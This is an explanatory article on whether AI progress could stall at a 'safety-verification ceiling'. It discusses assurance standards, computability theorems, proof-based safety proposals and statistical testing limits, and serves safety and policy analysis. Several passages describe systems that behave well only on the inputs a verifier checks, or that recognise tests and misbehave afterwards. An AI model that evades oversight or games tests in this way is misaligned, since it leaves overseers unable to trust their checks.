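# Whether a safety-verification ceiling depends on the confidence required

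## What is a safety-verification ceiling?

A safety-verification ceiling is a level of AI capability above which nobody can show that a system meets the safety standard in force. The idea is part of the plateau scenario, a picture of the long-term future in which AI progress stops permanently even though chips, data and ideas don't run short. Engineers know how to build a stronger system, or could find out, but nobody knows how to get one through the required safety check. Civilisation therefore stays at the last level that passed.

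Verification could become the bottleneck because developers train modern AI models instead of writing their behaviour by hand. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Evidence of safety therefore has to come largely from testing, monitoring and argument.

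How far that evidence can go depends on both the system and the confidence required. The second is easy to miss because people call AI "verifiable" or "unverifiable" without saying how confident they need to be, much as they might call a bridge "strong" without mentioning the load.

### Proposals to stop and wait

Some policy proposals would produce a plateau if verification never succeeded. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer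 Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to the same end. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit the largest training runs and restrict research towards superintelligence until developers can proceed without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposing a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy (2022) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. According to the announcement of his later book, Taylor & Francis' *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), he concludes that nobody should develop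 AI without proof that it can be controlled.

These proposals set different conditions for ending the halt. Yampolskiy requires proof. If no such proof exists, his rule is a permanent ban, even if everyone who voted for it expected a proof within a few years. The Future of Life Institute requires scientific consensus, which sounds easier to meet but leaves open what the scientists would have to agree on. One scientist might call a project safe at a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and another only at one in a billion.

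Bostrom lists a short moratorium that becomes "a de facto permaban" among the ways a pause could go wrong. He counts that as a loss because people would go without the medicine and protection that superintelligence might bring. Yet in his own model, never launching superintelligence is the best policy when the initial risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it.

A ceiling also has to be enforced to produce a plateau, because a developer who ignores the standard can build past the ceiling without verifying anything. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

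### What an assurance standard contains

An assurance standard sets out what somebody must show before a system may go ahead. It has at least five parts: the harm, the tolerance, the unit of exposure, the confidence level and the burden of proof. Changing any of them can create or remove a ceiling.

Defining a safety-verification ceiling starts with specifying the harm, because "safe" alone does not identify an event. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, work from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. The paper observed that AI companies did not seem to have such limits and relied instead on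 capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A capability threshold marks the point at which a developer should worry, but it does not specify how large a chance of harm is too large.

A standard may also count only marginal risk, the risk that a system adds beyond a chosen baseline, such as the models already available. Suppose existing models create a 2% chance of some disaster this year and a new model would raise it to 2.1%. The new model would fail a limit of 1% on total risk, as would a model that added no risk at all. But it would pass a limit of 0.5 percentage points on marginal risk, because it adds only 0.1.

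The tolerance, τ, is the highest probability of the harm that the standard permits. A standard that requires proof is meant to set τ at zero, while every other standard sets it above zero.

A probability means little without a unit of exposure, such as a flight, a year or a model. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) estimates about one serious accident per 10 million commercial flights, based on roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year. The same record makes at least one serious accident in any given year about 95% likely, if accidents occur independently. Price offers the per-flight figure as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. But the AI equivalent of a flight could be a training run, a single conversation or a year of operation by every copy of a model, and these would give very different standards.

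When exposure is measured in time, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over a century. A limit of 1% per century is therefore much stricter than a limit of 1% per year.

The confidence level is how sure one must be that the true risk lies below the tolerance. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a weather forecast to distinguish a prediction from the confidence in it. If a forecaster predicts sun all day, and past forecasts of sun have been right 19 times in 20, the confidence in that prediction is 95%. The prediction and the confidence in it remain separate even when the prediction is itself a probability.

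A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer can probably earn less confidence in a very strong claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk at all, than in a weaker one, such as that the chance of losing more than a given number of lives is below some percentage. Even modest confidence is hard to reach. In a fragment of a safety case with just seven components, far fewer than a complete case has, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. They assumed that the components were independent and that the argument needed all seven.

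Finally, the burden of proof settles what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, so that it misses very few who are. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting many innocent ones. Price concludes that when one kind of error is much worse than the other, the side that risks the worse error should carry the heavier burden. With human extinction at stake, that burden falls on whoever wants to set the concern aside.

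The plateau scenario depends on who carries the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence puts a system's risk between zero and 5%, and τ is 1%. The project stops if the developer must show that the risk is below 1%, but goes ahead if critics must show that it is above 1%, even though the evidence is the same. There is a ceiling only when the developer carries the burden, and the cases below assume this.

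### True risk, best estimate and demonstrable bound

Disputes about AI safety often confuse three numbers. The true risk is the actual chance that a system causes the harm, given how it works and how people will use it. Nobody observes it directly. The best estimate is the probability a well-informed person would assign after looking at the evidence. The demonstrable risk bound is the lowest upper limit on the true risk that the evidence supports at the required confidence.

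Such figures can differ widely, as they did for the Space Shuttle. After *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the investigating commission that they aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000. Price recounts that engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. At most one of those figures was close to the true risk. Neither was a demonstrable bound, because neither was based on large statistical trials.

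An assurance standard of this kind applies to the upper bound on risk that the evidence supports. In an invented example, a system has a true risk of 1 in 10 million and experts' best estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the evidence supports only an upper bound of 1 in 50. If τ is 1 in 1,000, the system fails, although it is extremely safe and most experts think it safe enough. A ceiling therefore does not imply that the systems above it are dangerous. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes a parallel formal claim, that any fixed, sound verifier has a level of complexity beyond which it cannot certify even cases that comply with the policy. A system that is too risky can also pass, because a valid statistical method at a 95% confidence level may give a bound below the true risk up to one time in twenty.

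Why not simply calculate the risk very carefully and use the result as the bound? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the basic reason. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

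In their worked example, the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the report's published figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly concludes that the upper limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, consists mostly of the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

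Strictly, the formula corrects a best estimate. The same problem is worse for a demonstrable bound, because someone has to defend the figures for P(not A) and P(X | not A) to a sceptic, and those are the hardest figures to defend.

### A simple formal statement

Nobody has fitted the following illustration to real AI systems. Let c be a system's capability and E the effort put into assuring its safety, in any mix of time, money and testing. Let u(c, E) be the demonstrable risk bound at capability c after effort E, with the harm, unit of exposure and confidence level held fixed.

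A safety-verification ceiling exists at tolerance τ if there is some capability c* such that, for every c at or above c*, no amount of effort E brings u(c, E) to τ or below.

The words "for every c at or above c*" exclude a gap, meaning a range of capability in which systems can't be verified even though stronger ones can. A gap could still stop a civilisation that increases capability one step at a time, but it is a different problem. "No amount of effort" is also strict, so if verification would take 10,000 years, there is no ceiling by this definition.

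Whether a ceiling exists depends on the assurance floor, the value below which no amount of effort can push the bound. Suppose that, for every system above a certain capability, the bound starts 10 percentage points above the floor, and each year of assurance work halves that gap. The table gives the number of whole years such a system takes to meet the standard under each of three invented floors.

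| Tolerance τ | Floor of zero, never quite reached | Floor of 1 in 10,000 | Floor of 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 years | 4 years | never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 years | 7 years | never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 years | never | never |
| zero | never | never | never |

If the floor is zero, the bound keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, so only a tolerance of τ = 0 creates a barrier. Any positive tolerance, however strict, can be met after a long enough wait, and society can choose how long to wait.

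With a floor of 1 in 10,000, a barrier exists for every tolerance below that value. Raising the tolerance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 turns an absolute prohibition into a seven-year delay. The two columns are nearly identical for the first few years, so someone watching the bound fall from 10% to 1% could not tell which column applied to them.

The floor of 1 in 5 is different in kind if 1 in 5 exceeds any risk a society would accept, because even the loosest acceptable standard would then be out of reach. Whether it does is a value judgement, and people disagree widely about it. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence would lengthen the remaining life expectancy of people alive today at any risk of annihilation below about 97%. His calculation assumes that success would bring lifespans of around 1,400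 years, and it leaves out future generations. On his figures, a floor of 1 in 5 might not be an obstacle.

Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent safety argument reduces the doubt left by the first but never removes it. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all of them are flawed is one in a million for two independent arguments and one in a billion for three. If independent arguments could be added without limit, the floor would be zero. But real arguments share assumptions. If they all rest on one premise that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, and nobody can offer any reassurance about what happens if it is, more arguments cannot lower the bound below 1 in 10,000. A high floor would require a worse problem, such as a dangerous system that behaves exactly like a safe one in every test anyone can devise.

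The table also uses the same floor for every system above the chosen capability. If the floor rises with capability, AI could move from the first column to the last, and a looser tolerance would raise the ceiling without removing it.

Impossibility theorems do not by themselves show which case describes advanced AI. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying system will stay safe, but such a result is compatible with all three floors in the table. Which case applies depends on how high the floor is and whether it rises as systems become more capable.

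## What happens if proof is required?

Requiring proof sets the tolerance τ at zero, so someone must show that the harm cannot happen. Several theorems in computer science restrict such proofs, but they do not rule them out for every sufficiently general AI system, although they can seem to at first.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice published the best known of these theorems in 1953. It concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program does with each input, not on how its code is written. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

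The proof rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when run on w. Now suppose somebody had a perfect checker for a property P. Choose a program q that has P, and assume that a program that runs forever without any output lacks it. (If the silent program has P, choose a q that lacks it and the argument works the other way round.) For any M and w, write a new program N that does two things with an input y:

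1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. If that run ever stops, compute q(y) and output it.

If M halts on w, N behaves exactly like q, so N has P. If M never halts on w, N never outputs anything, so N lacks P. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on N to determine whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do in every case.

Replacing step 2 with a forbidden action, such as sending a company's files to an outsider, gives a safety version. N is then safe exactly when M never stops. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses this construction to show that no sound checking procedure, however long it runs, can confirm every program that obeys the rule "never send the files", even though watching a program long enough will expose any violation.

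It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. If a program contains no instruction for sending files and no way of acquiring one, a reader can establish that it never sends them. A regulator can also approve only programs that come with proofs. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system already works much like this. It admits extensions to the system's core only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

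For any gate that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the gate's own rules, that the gate will never approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the gate would therefore be approving an unsafe program. Since the gate never does that, no certificate exists, and the program searches forever without performing the forbidden action.

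The theorems show only that every gate rejects at least one safe system. This is much weaker than a safety-verification ceiling, because the rejected systems might be ones that nobody wants.

### The argument that generality and proof conflict

Gumbau Mezquita tries to extend the claim from "some" systems to "every general system". He calls a verifier sound if it never approves an unsafe system, complete if it approves every safe one, and tractable if it finishes in a reasonable time. He argues that no verifier for advanced AI can be all three.

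When a system can receive unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, possibly including the statement that a given AI is safe. Considering only finite machines doesn't remove the difficulty. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure, so none can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. An algorithm can check one fixed finite machine, but in the worst case the check is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean impractically slow.

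A regulator can work within this trilemma by giving up completeness and using a verifier that is sound and fast but rejects some safe systems. Any standard that places the burden of proof on the developer already allows such rejections.

Gumbau Mezquita's more ambitious argument concerns self-modification. He models self-improvement as a rule that takes a program and returns its next version. He argues that no algorithm can tell from a certified program whether the next version will still be safe, unless the system has stopped changing what it does. He counts a system as general only if it keeps changing what it does, and concludes that no general system can be permanently certifiable.

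Much of that conclusion comes from the definition. A frozen model that outperformed every human scientist would count as narrow, because its behaviour no longer changed. The dichotomy doesn't limit how capable such a system can be.

There is also a gap in the proof. The theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a modification preserves its safety status. The corollary says this remains impossible when we already know that the current version is safe, which doesn't follow. In his own example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the modification leaves a program that answers at most one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and predicting this takes no ingenuity at all. One can repair the claim for some modification rules, for instance by making the next version's safety depend on a halting puzzle stored in the current one. But Gumbau Mezquita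 himself accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers limit the system to a small set of permitted changes. (Asking a system to prove its own successors safe raises a separate problem, the Löbian obstacle.)

He argues that a second AI used as a verifier would need to be as general as the first, and so would be just as hard to certify. This is plausible if the verifier has to work out the answer itself, but much less plausible if the first AI has to supply a proof, because a simple program can check a proof that only a very capable one could find. He objects that the AI could then not take safe actions whose proofs were too complex, but this would make it less useful, not less safe.

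### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues (2025, *Scientific Reports*) propose designing systems that avoid the problem. As Gumbau Mezquita describes it, developers would build only finite systems guaranteed to halt, so that a verifier could in principle check every case.

Requiring programs to halt is not enough, because Pérez-Acle gives a family of programs that always halt and yet no general checker works for all of them. For a chosen machine M, the program takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Whether it outputs 0 for every n depends on whether M ever halts. The proposal therefore also needs a limit on input length. With both limits, there are finitely many cases to check, and the problem becomes decidable.

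Gumbau Mezquita replies that safety would have to hold across all finite configurations, which is again undecidable. This matters if the system can turn itself into any finite machine, but not for a fixed design on known hardware, which requires certifying only one configuration.

His other reply, that finite checks can be hopelessly slow, is stronger. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so 300 bits give more states than atoms in the observable universe. A time limit doesn't make perfect checking fast either. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that answers well within the time limit is wrong about this program. In the worst case, then, a checker that is always right is hardly faster than running the program in a sealed environment for the full period.

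Melo and colleagues are right that designers can remove undecidability, but Gumbau Mezquita is also right that the remaining check may take an impossible amount of work. That isn't strictly a ceiling, but it would stop a civilisation as surely as one.

### Does permitting a small error help?

One way to permit error is to lower the confidence level, so that the checker may occasionally be wrong. Pérez-Acle shows that this doesn't help while the tolerance stays at zero, that is, while the checker must still judge every program. Anyone with a randomised checker that was right at least two times in three on each program could turn it into one that was always right.

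Suppose instead that the system itself may misbehave on a small share of inputs. "Sends the files on at most 1% of these inputs" is still a behavioural property, so no algorithm can decide it for every program if programs can run indefinitely. A tolerance helps once there is also a limit on exposure, such as a maximum running time, because testers can then run the system on randomly chosen inputs and count the failures. A system that misbehaves on 1% of inputs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 such tests without a failure.

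Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verification stays intractable even with a tolerance above zero. The proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. Yao imagines an AI system that takes m bits as input and behaves safely exactly when they make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Checking this is coNP-complete, which means computer scientists expect no efficient method to work in every case. If the system is not perfectly safe, it fails on at least one of the 2^m possible inputs, so a tolerance below 2^-m allows no failures and the problem is as hard as before.

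The result holds only for tolerances that small. Yao suggests that society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from high-impact systems, and says this rate falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the region shrinks as the system grows, so at one in a billion the theorem covers systems with at most 29 bits of input, or about 537 million possible inputs. A computer that tested 1,000 inputs a second could try all of them in less than a week. With 30 bits or more, a single failing input is within the tolerance, and the proof no longer applies. It can still be very hard to decide whether a borderline system meets the tolerance, but a regulator can reject borderline systems.

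The paper also contains a general theorem that would extend impossibility results from perfect safety to every positive tolerance. Its proof gets a set inclusion backwards, treating the systems that meet a loose limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. For example, if a system has one adjustable number and its error rate equals that number's distance from zero, only one setting is perfectly safe, but a range of settings gives an error rate below 1%. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random policies, a small but nonzero share (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%.

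Gumbau Mezquita's "faithful evasion" theorem applies to verifiers that check a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and approve the system if it behaves correctly on all of them. For any such verifier, there is an evolving system that is unsafe at every stage, yet the verifier approves it each time. The system behaves well on the inputs that the verifier will check and badly on all the others.

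The proof works only if the possible inputs are unlimited and the system is constructed with advance knowledge of which ones the verifier will examine. It also assumes that the verifier sees only the system's behaviour, not its code or weights, and that a single violation on any input makes the system unsafe. Secret random tests would catch the system in the proof almost immediately, since it misbehaves on nearly every input, but they would miss a system that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The theorem shows that such a system is possible but does not establish how likely anyone is to build one.

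The papers by Gumbau Mezquita, Pérez-Acle and Yao are recent preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Yao wrote in June 2025 that a computer-checked version of the core theorems was still in progress. The classical results of Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot are well established, but applying them to advanced AI calls for more caution.

### Does worst-case hardness matter for a system built to be checked?

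All these hardness results show that for any efficient checker, some system will defeat it. Yao defends this worst-case approach by arguing that capable AI systems search for edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case.

The defence conflates the worst input to a given system with the worst choice of system. An AI or a malicious user may well seek out the most dangerous input, and a proof of safety has to cover it. But the hardness theorems concern the choice of system, which the designer can influence. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a short program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Nobody can currently certify this program, but a designer who wanted a certifiable program would leave out the forbidden action.

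Pérez-Acle's simulations show that how well a safety test works depends heavily on where the programs come from. About 1.6% of 2.2 million short random programs were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every unsafe program whose status the simulation could settle. When he wrote programs to defeat each of seven quick checkers, every checker failed every time.

We can therefore infer little from worst-case hardness about a system that engineers designed to be checked. But nothing in ordinary training makes it easy to prove things about how modern AI models work. If a model were also trying to get past the checker, it would be closer to the hostile programs than to the random ones. Requiring proof might then favour some other kind of AI.

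### The case for proof

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only dependable way to control an AI much more intelligent than people, because even such an AI cannot do what is provably impossible. They propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the required rules. A malicious user could not get such a system to break a rule, and someone who stole it would still need compliant hardware to run it.

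Dalrymple and colleagues call a related research programme guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. The guarantee may be a bound on probability. Somebody could prove that the risk is below one in a million according to the model, so requiring proof doesn't have to mean requiring zero risk.

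Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, suggests that developers could have their most powerful neural networks write ordinary software, together with proofs that it meets a specification written by people. Developers then wouldn't need to verify the networks themselves. He compares this to asking a brilliant engineer to write down the algorithm for steering a rocket rather than putting the engineer at the controls. People wouldn't have to understand the code or the proof, because a program of about 300 lines could check the proof. He also conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into verified code. If so, verification could become easier as capability grows.

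There is some evidence that AI can do this kind of work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write code, usually a single function, and prove that it met the specification. The models generally had five attempts and saw the error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust code) and 27% in Lean.

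Tegmark also reports that success rose from 68% to 96% in a year on an easier task, in which models fill in the missing hints that let a verifier confirm an existing program. The 96% counts a task as solved if any of the models solved it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model reached about 89%, which is the fair figure to compare with 68%. The improvement is still large, and current models probably do better, since these measurements date from 2025.

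The checker rejects failed attempts, so a low success rate, such as 27%, takes more time and computing power but doesn't let faulty code through. If proof-writing were the only obstacle, requiring proof would look increasingly practical.

### What a proof leaves unproved

A proof shows that a system satisfies a specification, given a model of the world. The specification may still fail to capture what people care about, and the model may be inaccurate.

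Even small programs can have errors in their specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications they had translated between languages and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy without doing anything useful. Some had lost a condition in translation, and in others the human authors had left out part of what they meant. A complete specification for "don't manipulate people" is far harder to write, because nobody has an exact definition of manipulation.

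Models of the world raise a similar difficulty. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check covered the logic of the design but gave no guarantee against a defective transistor or anything else that might go wrong during the descent. The same limit applies to self-driving cars, whose sensors give only a noisy picture of the road.

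Proponents of guaranteed safe AI give the example of a DNA synthesis machine that would refuse to make dangerous sequences. Proving that an unfamiliar sequence is harmless would require a model of its effects on the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated about 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, which was near the limit of what anyone could do. A body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells, and some harms take years to appear.

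Designers can sometimes avoid modelling the difficult part. They could restrict the machine to an approved list of sequences, and an engineer could prove, without simulating a single cell, that it never departed from the list. This would block many useful new sequences, much as eBPF rejects some safe extensions. Somebody would still have to judge, from ordinary biological evidence, that everything on the list was harmless. The proof shifts the uncertainty to the list, where it may be easier to examine, but can't remove the chance that an assumption is wrong.

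### What a zero-tolerance standard permits

Taken literally, a requirement to prove that a system will never cause harm in the physical world forbids every AI system, including those already in use, and would forbid bridges and aircraft too. Under this reading, better mathematics would never lift the ban that Yampolskiy proposes. No proof about a program covers everything that can happen when somebody runs it, so the ceiling would remain even if every program were easy to verify, and it doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

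Requiring proof that a system never breaks a written specification, within a stated model, is much less restrictive. It permits verified software and possibly very powerful tools, such as a program that designs circuits or controls a spacecraft. It excludes systems that people want because nobody can write down the task in full, such as a general adviser or an AI that runs a company. None of the theorems above shows that this kind of proof becomes impossible beyond a certain level of capability.

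Tegmark's plan has a further problem under such a standard, because the network that writes the verified code is powerful and unverified. A standard that applies only to deployed software would allow developers to use the network. One that also applies to training the network or running it inside a laboratory would prohibit this, and the verified tools would never be written.

Even where the standard allows a system to go ahead, the tolerance for harm is no longer really zero, because a regulator who accepts the proof also accepts some chance that the specification or the model is wrong. The regulator cannot estimate that chance from the proof itself.

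## How small a risk can evidence establish?

A regulator who accepts some risk needs to know how small a risk a developer can demonstrate. The most direct way to estimate that risk is to run the system many times and count the failures. Testers only have to recognise a failure, without understanding how the system works inside or writing down everything it should do.

### Trials without a failure

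Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and no trial affects another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees n trials without a failure wants to rule out a failure probability of p or more. If the true probability were that high, a clean run would have a chance of at most (1 − p)^n. The tester therefore picks a small number α, the chance of being misled that is worth accepting, and runs enough trials that:

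(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of trials that will do:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

The confidence level is 1 − α, so 95% confidence means α = 0.05.

| Failure probability to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 trials | 4,603 trials | 6,905 trials |
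| 10^-6 (1 in a million) | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |
| 10^-9 (1 in a billion) | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 6.9 billion |

The number of trials depends far more on the tolerance than on the confidence level. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the formula becomes n ≈ ln(1/α) / p. A tolerance a thousand times stricter therefore takes a thousand times as many trials. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes the tester fifty times less likely to pass a system exactly at the limit, yet takes only about 2.3 times as many trials.

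If a standard is impossible to meet, a regulator gains little by accepting less confidence. Even at 50% confidence, ruling out a failure probability of one in a billion takes about 690 million trials. If the regulator instead tolerates a failure probability of one in a million, 3 million trials are enough for 95% confidence.

The test also rejects many systems that meet the standard. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and 2,995 trials, a system that just meets the standard passes about one time in twenty. A system with a tenth of the allowed risk passes about three times in four. A tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, but must then run about 4,700 trials.

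Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the formula holds only if the trials accurately represent real use and whoever or whatever judges the results reports a failure exactly when there is one. An AI system that behaved differently whenever it recognised a test would break the first condition.

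Catastrophes add another difficulty, because nobody can responsibly run a trial that might cause one. Testers have to use a stand-in, such as a simulated power grid or a sealed computer network, and assume that a system that behaves well there would also behave well in the real world.

### Why testing falls short for critical software

Civil aviation requires some critical equipment to have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. At a constant failure rate λ, a system survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so showing with confidence 1 − α that the rate is below λ takes t = ln(1/α) / λ failure-free hours. For 10^-9 per hour at 95% confidence, this is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years for one unit. Ten thousand units running in parallel would need 34 years.

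The requirement is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that meeting it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft may have many critical systems.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similarly discouraging result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A single unit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and even with 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

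Testers could instead fix each bug as it appeared, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate to predict when it would be low enough. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input had dropped from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted curve reached the required level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Even that estimate assumes the curve holds at failure rates far below any the experimenters had measured.

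Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

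Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second. If the system handles ten inputs a second in normal use, testing is no faster than real use, and the first failure in Butler and Finelli's example is still more than a million years away on average. If it handles one input a month, the average wait is 16 days. A flight control system is clearly like the first case, while an emergency shutdown system might be closer to the second. Even 16 days is optimistic, because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and somebody also has to check the answers.

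Computers have become much cheaper since 1993. A company that could run a million copies of an AI model at once would collect 3 billion hours of operation in about four months, but it would also have to judge all of that behaviour correctly. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues more generally that once enough simulated tests can be run, confidence depends on whether the simulator and the judge of failures are trustworthy.

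Another approach is redundancy, which works well for hardware. For software, its benefit depends on whether the programs fail independently. If three programs written by separate teams vote on every output, and each fails independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about a 10^-8 chance of failure per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the hourly chance could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

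The evidence is against independence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of the same program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at 99% confidence. Other researchers confirmed the result.

Longer testing doesn't easily settle whether critical programs fail independently, either. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then claim that the system is about 1,000 times safer than it is.

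None of this sets one numerical limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people often credited them with a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5, when they had argued that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Testing can often support modest claims. After Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was licensed, extensive testing supported, with high confidence, a failure probability of 10^-3 per demand for its main protection software. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

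Butler and Finelli saw two possible responses and disliked both. One was to lower the requirement to a level that can be tested, and the other was to give up on measuring whether systems meet it. Aviation regulators took the second course for software and rely largely on how developers build and check it. Littlewood and Strigini thought a lower requirement could be reasonable for some systems, at least early in their working life. The decision would then openly concern how much risk society accepts, and nobody would have to claim more than the technical evidence supports.

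### What prior beliefs can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how simple its design is or how well its developers' earlier products performed. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results. The tester starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in.

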